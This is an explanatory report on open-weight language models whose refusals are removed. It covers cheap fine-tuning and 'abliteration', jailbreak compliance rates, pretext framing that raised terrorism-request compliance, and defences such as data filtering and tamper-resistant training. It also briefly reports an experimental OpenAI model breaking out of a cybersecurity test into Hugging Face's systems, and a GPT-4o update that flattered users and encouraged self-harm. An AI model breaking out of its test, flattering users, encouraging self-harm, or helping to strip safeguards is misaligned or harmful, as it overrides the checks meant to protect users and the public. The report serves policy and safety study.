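# Open-weight language models with their safeguards removed: the evidence on criminal misuse and national security

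## What open weights are, and why a model's refusals can be removed

An open-weight language model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, for anyone to download, run and change. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. Publishing weights became a political issue in 2023 with Meta's Llama 2.

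On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, hosted a closed forum on artificial intelligence for more than twenty technology executives and advocates. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said his team had removed Llama 2's safety controls with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Washington Post reported the exchange, citing two people familiar with the meeting. Senators who attended later said the weapon was anthrax and that Zuckerberg had pointed to YouTube. By their account, Harris replied that no such guides come up there and that the model gave far more detail.

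Harris was talking about whether the model will answer, while Zuckerberg's reply was about whether the answer adds anything to what a determined person could find anyway. Zuckerberg did not dispute what Harris had said, and both could have been right. Neither account of the meeting mentions a biologist checking the instructions. Most of the evidence gathered since then addresses only one of these two questions, so it is important to know which one a given figure relates to.

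### Weights, and who holds them

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each prediction is a long calculation using numbers called weights, which are set during training. Meta published Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and get text back. OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models this way. People often loosely call models with downloadable weights "open source". The formal definition of open source requires an account of the training data, and none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with one.

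A developer keeps little control over a model file once it is out, as Meta found in 2023. In February it offered the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the full model appeared online within days. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, the two senators complained that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". Meta persuaded hosting sites to take copies down, but this did not affect the copies people already had. In July it released Llama 2 openly, under a licence that forbids illegal uses.

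### How Meta trained Llama 2 to refuse

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in detail. Meta first pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, adjusting the weights so that it better predicted each next token. For the largest version, this took about 1.7 million hours of processor time. Meta left out some sites that hold a lot of personal information about private individuals but did not otherwise filter the text. Its researchers argued that a model trained on unfiltered text is more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech and needs fewer examples during later safety training. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has not been trained to refuse.

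Safety training is further training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. At Meta it started with examples written by people, each pairing a provocative request with the answer the model should give. The company collected 27,540 written examples for all purposes. Only a few thousand concerned safety, because the model learned the pattern quickly and Meta then switched to having annotators write a request and choose the better of two answers from the model.

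From about 1.4 million of these choices Meta trained two further models, called reward models, one to score answers for helpfulness and one to score them for safety. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to request x. The basic training rule makes this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here y_c is the answer people chose, y_r the answer they rejected, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Meta then had the chat model produce several answers to each request, kept the one with the highest score and trained the model on it. Later versions added reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights directly towards higher scores.

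In another technique, developers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile requests, collected the more careful answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. Meanwhile, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to get bad answers from successive versions. For the smallest model, successful attempts fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

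This tuning changed the model's behaviour a great deal. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version wrote one with a story about a stolen wallet, while the latest version refused and lectured the user on ethics. On a standard test of toxic language, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time and the chat version 0.01%. Touvron and colleagues conceded that the tuning sometimes "goes too far" and makes the model decline innocent requests.

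### Why the knowledge stays when the refusals go

Meta wrote that it had tried to reduce what the model could offer on subjects such as bioterrorism. But the methods it described train the model to favor one kind of answer over another, and none of them finds and removes specific knowledge.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove or substantially modify afterwards. The proportions at Meta fit this. Its comparisons averaged about 800 tokens each, so the whole set comes to roughly 1.1 billion tokens, less than a tenth of one percent of the pretraining text. (Proportions alone prove little, since a small amount of training can have large effects.)

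*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tests this more directly. The researchers separated out the shallow part of what this later training had changed, leaving aside the deeper knowledge that depends on how tokens interact inside the model. They then added only the shallow part to a base model, which eliminated the risks completely on their safety and toxicity tests. The shallow part explained less of the improvement in mathematics. So refusal seems to be mostly shallow, at least in the models they studied, and a person can change it without changing much of the deeper knowledge. Meta's testers saw something similar in some intermediate versions of Llama 2, which declared a request inappropriate and then answered it anyway.

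*Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), from the Senate forum, lists the safeguards that Meta could build in: selecting the training data, testing the models for weaknesses, fine-tuning them (training them further on chosen examples), and having cloud companies add filters. Testing and fine-tuning produce refusals, which the holder of the weights can remove. The filters run on the cloud company's machines, so a private copy lacks them. Only the choice of data would have limited what the model knew, and Meta had decided not to filter dangerous material out of Llama 2's training data.

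Meta can point out that its testers checked whether Llama 2 could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and called the findings "marginal". If the model contained little useful information about these weapons, removing its refusals did not help users much in making them. This is Zuckerberg's argument again, and it depends on how capable the model is.

### Three ways to get a forbidden answer

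A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. It works on closed models too. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still refuses the same requests from users who don't use the jailbreak, and an operator who notices it can try to block it.

Safeguard removal is a lasting change to a model's weights that stops it from refusing requests. The altered model is often called "uncensored" or "abliterated". Its users don't need specially worded prompts to get around refusals, and its maker can share copies.

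Some models refuse few requests to begin with because their developers gave them little or no safety training. One example is the base version of Llama 2, which Meta published alongside the chat version. Touvron and colleagues warned that developers should deploy the base model only after significant safety tuning, but nothing in the file enforces that advice.

Harris described an altered model. In another press account of the same forum, the model answered after some prompting, which sounds more like a jailbreak. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better safety training can help against jailbreaks, and it would help where a developer had skimped on it. It helps against someone who rewrites the weights only if the training is hard to undo.

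### What an operator can do that a publisher cannot

Refusals are only one of the protections around a closed model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer who hosts a model can also monitor usage, limit how fast anyone uses it, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Casper and colleagues also describe customer identity checks and external filters that scan requests and answers.

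| Protection | Closed model | Downloaded copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Customers cannot edit the weights directly, though jailbreaks may work | The holder can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | The operator runs them on its own servers | The holder can switch them off |
| Accounts and identity checks | The operator can require them and ban a customer | None |
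| Monitoring and usage limits | The operator sees the traffic and can investigate it | The developer sees nothing |
| Updates | The operator can change the model for everyone | The holder can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The operator ends the service | Existing copies go on working |

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could only have published a better one and asked people to switch.

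These losses apply to downloaded copies, but many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter and monitor much as OpenAI does. The largest models are also hard to run privately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that serving and fine-tuning them takes expertise, and concludes that misuse risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated users as the concern. These limits are only partly reassuring, because one skilled person can alter a model and share it with thousands who could not have altered it themselves.

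The operator's control also has drawbacks. This summer an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. Hall (2026) reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Open weights also let people work on private data without sending it to anyone, adapt models to neglected languages, and audit a model without asking its developer's permission. Anyone arguing for restricting open weights has to take the loss of these benefits into account.

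### Measuring the two questions

One harmless example can illustrate three terms that recur in the evidence. Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse every request for a toffee recipe.

The *compliance rate* is the share of prohibited requests that a model answers rather than refuses. Suppose toffee recipes are prohibited and a tester sends 100 requests for them. If the original model answers 4 and an altered version answers 97, their compliance rates are 4% and 97%. The compliance rate does not measure whether the recipes work.

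*Uplift* is how much further a person gets with the model than with other available sources. To measure it, a researcher might ask two groups of novices to make toffee, giving one group the altered model and the internet and the other group the internet alone. If 12 of 20 make decent toffee with the model and 11 of 20 without it, the uplift is small and could well be due to chance, despite the 97%.

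*Marginal risk is* the risk that publishing a model's weights adds to the risk from closed models and existing information. In the toffee example, it is the extra toffee that gets made because the developer published the weights. This excludes toffee that people would have made anyway, using a cookbook or a recipe they talked a closed model into giving. Even a large uplift over cookbooks could leave little marginal risk if a closed model would have helped just as much. Marginal risk could also be large when the uplift per person is modest, if publication gives access to many people whom the operator of a closed model would have banned.

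Harris made a claim about compliance, and Zuckerberg replied with a point about uplift or perhaps marginal risk. His remark in the committee room is not enough to tell which he meant.

### From Llama 2 to the models of late 2026

Llama 2 was weak even when it was new. Its largest version solved 29.9% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) put Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), forty times as many as the largest Llama 2. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. It planned to publish the full weights within ten days, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

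A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and the American model Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla estimated the lag in September at a little over four months. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put it at less than a year. The measures differ, so the drop from one figure to the next is weaker evidence of a shrinking lag than it appears, but all of them put the lag at less than a year. An ability that appears in a closed model, where accounts and filters restrict its use, is therefore likely to appear soon in an open-weight model whose refusals the holder can remove.

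By August 2025, open-weight models had nearly caught up with closed ones in at least one sensitive area. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on tacit biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting before releasing it, and that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably.

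Use has also shifted, with Chinese open-weight models making up seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, according to Mozilla figures that Hall cites. These models also do more than answer questions. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can give it access to files and let it run code. Mozilla judged that open models now perform tasks of under eight hours as well as closed ones. Zuckerberg's reply in 2023 was about information, for which a web search was a fair comparison, but using a model that can carry out a day's work is more like hiring someone.

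## Experiments on whether built-in safeguards survive changes to the weights

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) cut the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% on two tests. They spent less than $200, compared with Tristan Harris's earlier $800.

One of those tests had 520 prompts. The altered model refused about 1% of them, or roughly five, and answered about 515. Allowing for chance, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 2.2%. The larger limitation is that compliance rates don't measure whether any of the answers were correct.

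Models have grown since then, but removing their safeguards has stayed affordable. In 2026 researchers demonstrated targeted removal of safeguards on a model with a trillion weights, fourteen times as many as the largest Llama 2. *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post (Vonk, 2026), puts the cost for GLM-5.3, a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, at about $1,200, which a hobbyist could afford. That figure is second-hand and only a rough guide.

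The capabilities of open-weight models have changed far more than the price of removing their safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build complete, working cyberattacks on its own. Vonk reports that in their tests it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts against a browser component, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release as too dangerous, succeeded in 56. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and keeps its own models closed. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, so an attacker might not need to pay to have them removed.

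### What removal does to the rest of the model

People who share altered models tend to claim that the change removes refusals and leaves everything else intact. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this by comparing two open-weight models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, with an altered copy of each. The task was to predict whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Each version made five attempts at each prediction for 60 shares over 18 weeks, which gave 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in all. None of the versions ever refused, so any difference between a model and its altered copy had to be a side effect of the alteration.

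After their safeguards were removed, both models bet on a rise more often when given the same evidence, by 12.2 percentage points for the Google model and 7.4 points for the Alibaba model. Both also used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in the Google model and rose by about 11 points out of 100 in the Alibaba model.

This is evidence of changed judgement more than of lost ability. The altered Alibaba model followed its instructions as well as the original did. The altered Google model did worse only at naming a specific price or level that would change its answer, which it did in 85% of cases, down from 95%. None of the four versions could predict the market, so the experiment can't show whether removing safeguards makes a model worse at something it does well. Fafuła also tested altered copies from only one maker.

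One altered copy in the study also came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to discard that run and repeat it. Someone who downloads an altered model may encounter faults like this regardless of how removing the safeguards affected it. A little extra optimism doesn't hinder a fraudster who wants a persuasive letter, but it could matter more to someone relying on the model to warn them that a plan won't work.

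### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals does not remove its knowledge, so one defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by deleting documents on the subject before pretraining.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used filters to remove biology relevant to weapons from the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few terms from a keyword list to be flagged, and these were kept. The strictest filter removed the rest, 8.42% of the total. A milder version added a second check in the last stage of training, using a small model to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. That reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than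 1% of the computing used to train the models.

The researchers tested what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. So they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never compares the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

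The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples.) The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after pretraining. The difference was even greater when the training text was harmless. Further training on encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of those later protections, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

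When a model has learned a subject and then learned to suppress it, an attacker can recover the knowledge with a few examples because the weights still hold it. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to find material to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this material, more than computing power, could become the obstacle. The collection they used was only a harmless substitute, yet it and its tests had cost its makers over $200,000.

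Still, the attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the models' training data, and took around 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that some such attacks cost tens of dollars. Nobody has yet measured whether the need to collect the data would stop a determined group.

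Other work also suggests that filtering training data helps. *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, whereas *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens. The resulting models were ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as models that had undergone a leading form of "unlearning", training meant to erase knowledge a model has already learned. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which filtering suppressed the unwanted ability more strongly in larger models. That trend is encouraging, but the largest model in those experiments had 1.8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many.

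Filtering a model's training data also protects less when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the models could read the abstract before answering, those trained on filtered data did well. Adding one of the later protections made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held when the testers both retrained a model and gave it the documents. The researchers' partial answer is that a person could read easily found documents without the model, so the model adds less. That answer is weaker for a novice who can find a paper but can't understand it.

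Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has not reliably worked for general tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up from almost anything. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so removing it would hurt both. Fraud requires little special knowledge. A model that can write a good business letter can also write a fake one, and developers could not prevent this by removing any particular set of documents.

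One developer had discouraging results even in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the pretraining text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. This conflicts with *Deep Ignorance* less than it appears to, because the comparison tested halving the datasets, which left the other half to learn from, rather than removing a subject completely.

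### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards hard to remove from a model already trained on unfiltered data. In one common approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests, or still lacks dangerous knowledge, after each attack. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make removing them too expensive or tedious to be worthwhile.

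Inventors of defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the same defences, the best lasted several hundred. One reason is that attackers can use methods the developer did not train against. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a reason to leave them out.

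*TamperBench* (2026), a common set of tests meant to make results comparable across studies, found current defences against changes to the weights "largely unsuccessful under systematic stress testing". *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) found that cheap, well-known attacks raised the rate of harmful answers from two types of protected model from below 10% in most cases to between 16% and 96%. The newest attempt, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), compared two ways of training small models to refuse. One preserved more refusals under attacks resembling those used in training, but both failed under the smallest amount of fine-tuning the researchers tested.

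Filtering is therefore the stronger of the two defences on current evidence. But developers have to do it before training a model, so it can't be applied to models that people have already downloaded.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer that can't keep the safeguards on its model can still test what the model would do without them. Google and Meta had reported how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests, but Wallace and colleagues pointed out that those refusal rates describe only the version the developer releases. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it that it could.

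The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly 0% while its score on a difficult science test stayed about the same. They then trained it further in biology, with access to web browsing, and separately in cybersecurity.

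On a set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version passed the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered version stayed below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3, one of the company's closed models, by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than an open-weight model from DeepSeek that could also browse the web.

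The extra training did little to improve performance in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. In simulated computer networks, every version of the model, as well as o3, scored zero unless the testers gave hints.

OpenAI compared the altered model with a capability level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach this level in either field, and OpenAI released the weights.

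METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR thought the company had at least partly addressed all six of the urgent ones. One of those was only partly met because OpenAI has never published what score would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the model's scores but don't know the threshold they fell below. METR also noted that o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so it is only modestly reassuring that the model is weaker than o3. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

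OpenAI's case for release also rested on marginal risk, meaning the risk gpt-oss would add to that from models already available. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI had not given those models the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated them, and the added risk may be even smaller than the scores suggest. But every developer can make the same argument. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release adding much risk.

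### Has anyone else published such a test?

Adam Hadley, executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers of frontier models to try removing their own safeguards before release and to publish the results. He wrote in July 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind.

Taken literally, this claim is wrong about gpt-oss, because OpenAI had removed the refusals and published its results eleven months earlier. OpenAI also reported much more about what the altered model could do than a simple removal test would have revealed.

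Hadley's case is stronger if the emphasis is on "resistance", his word for the tests he wanted. A resistance test would measure how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards and whether they withstand some methods but not others. OpenAI assumed that an attacker would succeed. It removed the refusals with its own training method and did not report the minimum time or money needed, so its results don't show whether gpt-oss is harder to alter than Llama 2 was.

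His complaint is nearly right as a description of the industry. Casper and colleagues, writing in August 2026, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests done before release. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling may be a second. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to find the worst that the Inkling models could do. The company concluded that releasing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It acknowledged that Inkling was not among the most capable models, which may be why Casper and colleagues did not count it.

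Hadley's statement had one clear exception when he made it, and that case was reassuring because the model turned out to be fairly weak in the areas tested. By contrast, Fasano and colleagues examined GLM-5.3 after its release, when a bad result could no longer prevent people from downloading it.

### From the laboratory to real misuse

A successful laboratory attack shows that people with the testers' skills and budget can remove a model's safeguards. A failed attack is less conclusive. O'Brien and colleagues say their results give only a lower limit on what an attacker could get from a model, since a method they did not try might work better. The weights also stay in circulation while methods improve, so a defence that holds in 2026 may fail against methods invented in 2028.

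OpenAI's test partly avoids this problem because its attackers were strong. Few criminals have millions of dollars to spend on computing, and none have the company's training tools and staff. If such a team fails to make a model dangerous, most others will probably fail too, at least for a while. But Wallace and colleagues admit that their training datasets were small and that better supporting software might have drawn out more capability. Their finding is also limited to one model from 2025. That model's score of zero on the simulated networks doesn't predict how a model that can build working attacks on its own would perform.

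The tests also measure real harm only indirectly. Nearly all the biology results come from written or multiple-choice questions, and most of those questions are deliberately harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. No one in these studies cultured an organism, committed a robbery or broke into a company, so a high score does not measure how much a model would help someone do so.

Laboratory experiments also cannot show who would bother to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers play the part of criminals, and they are more skilled and patient than most real ones. Someone who wants a phishing email may be able to get it from an unaltered model, and someone planning a worse crime may never think of using a model. The experiments can show that removing refusals takes few resources. Evidence of how many people do it, and what they do afterward, has to come from download counts and court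 records.

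## Tests of which criminal requests models will answer

How much anyone gains by removing a model's refusals depends on how much the model refused before. Testers measure this by sending the model prohibited requests and counting how many it answers. Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both published such results. Unaltered models differ enormously in how much they refuse, and many answer requests that a terrorist or a hacker might send.

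### Seven kinds of request

The requests that matter for crime and national security fall into roughly seven categories, which differ in how plausibly an innocent person could make the same request.

| Category | Plainly criminal | Lawful requests that look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives and weapons | Making a bomb to hurt people | Quarrying, demolition, chemistry teaching, hunting |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material | Turning the material into a weapon | Vaccine research, medicine, reactor work, emergency planning |
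| Attack planning | Choosing victims and a time to strike | Event security, crime fiction, the study of past attacks |
| Avoiding detection | Hiding a plot from the police | Protecting a journalist's sources, escaping a violent partner |
| Hacking | Breaking into a system without permission | Testing one's own network, fixing flaws |
| Fraud | Tricking someone out of money | Training staff to spot scams |
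| Child sexual abuse material | Any request to produce it | None for producing it, though police and moderators ask how to detect it |

The last category is the only one with no lawful requests. Tech Against Terrorism tested for terrorism and CAISI for hacking, scams and biology, so their compliance rates don't apply to this category. In the other six, a lawful request and a criminal one can have the same wording and differ only in what the person intends to do with the answer, which the model can't verify.

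### The pilot of July 2026

Tech Against Terrorism launched its benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July 2026 and gave the main results in a press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Its staff had listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, from American, Chinese, French, Canadian and Emirati companies. Third parties had altered two of the open-weight models and posted them for download.

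The testers made it easy for the models to do well. They asked each question once, in written English, without jailbreaks or follow-up questions, and took the first answer even if it was a refusal.

Even so, the models refused outright in only 57% of nearly 2,500 responses. The largest group of non-refusals, 15% of all responses, opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway. The testers judged that around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what is easy to find with a web search, which leaves roughly one in ten that neither refused outright nor helped much.

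These totals include the two altered models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, a little over 90 each, the 25 unaltered models refused outright about 61% of the time, slightly above the overall rate. With so few answers per model, chance could move one model's refusal rate by ten percentage points in either direction. That is enough to change the order of models in the middle of a ranking, but far too little to explain the gap between the altered models and the rest. Another team has run a compliance test on 20 altered models.

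The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about keeping an operation secret or having AI agents plan and run one. Hadley's organisation concluded that developers had trained their models on the dangers they expected people to ask about.

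That is probably part of the reason, but lawful uses matter too. People cook with knives, and in many places they can buy guns legally. A model that refused 80% of questions about knives would frustrate its users, and they would complain to its developer. Improvised chemical weapons have no comparable lawful use, so the low refusal rate for them looks like a failure of training.

The testers also varied the reason given for each request while keeping the technical content the same. The user stated a wish to cause harm in one version, gave no purpose in another, and claimed to be a researcher in a third. Compliance was 17% when the user stated a wish to cause harm and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

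A terrorist who is willing to lie would therefore get answers at the 42% rate. The extra answers were not necessarily all mistakes. Someone studying how extremist groups raise money has a good reason to want an answer, and refusing would hinder people who work against terrorism. But instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous whoever receives them. A single compliance rate counts both kinds of answer, so a developer who tried to push it to zero would have to turn away many legitimate researchers.

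### Comparing answers with web searches

Zuckerberg objected at the Senate forum that the information is on the internet anyway, which most refusal tests don't address. To check this, the pilot's testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches for each prompt, gathered what a competent person could find from public sources in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, they also considered whether the answer was accurate.

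On those subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches had found. Nine gave accurate material that someone could act on.

This is better evidence than a refusal count because it includes a baseline. But "at least one" is an easy threshold to meet when each model gave about 90 answers, and the result depends heavily on the searcher's skill. The comparison also limited the search time, whereas a person planning an attack may have months and access to a library. Experts who spoke to the German broadcaster DW said a would-be terrorist can already find bomb-making information online fairly easily without AI.

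Hadley replies that the objection assumes the harm comes from one decisive disclosure. He argues that a model can do harm gradually over a long conversation by correcting a misunderstanding, easing a hesitation or treating the project as serious, which a search engine doesn't do. That seems plausible for a lonely person drifting towards violence, but the pilot can't support it because every exchange ended after one answer.

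### The October run and its pass mark

In October 2026 the organisation put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. In some requests, the user began by saying he was a terrorist who meant to cause mass harm. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026).

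The second condition is very strict. A model with a 1% chance of fully answering any given mass-casualty request has about a 63% chance of fully answering at least one of 100 such requests, and therefore of failing. This strictness makes sense when a single answer could help kill people and a real attacker could keep asking until the model gave one. But a failing result doesn't distinguish a model that refuses nearly every request from one that refuses almost none.

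The share of models that failed also depends on which models the testers chose. Every altered model failed, so the failure rate among unaltered models must have been lower than the overall three in five. For example, if 26 of 130 models had been altered, half of the other 104 would have failed.

The before-and-after comparison is more informative because the model and the test were the same, so the difference in scores is the effect of the alteration. *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after its safeguards were removed. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the altered version gave specific answers on financing terrorism, carrying out attacks and spreading extremist ideas. The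 original had refused such requests.

Meta replied that it evaluates its models for safety and that its policies prohibit harmful or illegal uses. The score of 97 suggests that its training worked well on the version it released. A licence that prohibits such uses is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

A model this small has much less knowledge than Kimi K3, so some of the altered version's answers to a terrorist will be vague or wrong. Models comply with almost all requests once their safeguards are removed, so their compliance rates no longer distinguish a fairly harmless model from a dangerous one. The difference then depends on each model's knowledge and capabilities.

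### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

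Accounts of tests comparing DeepSeek with American models tend to omit that the testers used a common jailbreak. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, but it does not say whether the testers used a jailbreak. They probably did, because TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives compliance rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, both with public jailbreaks.

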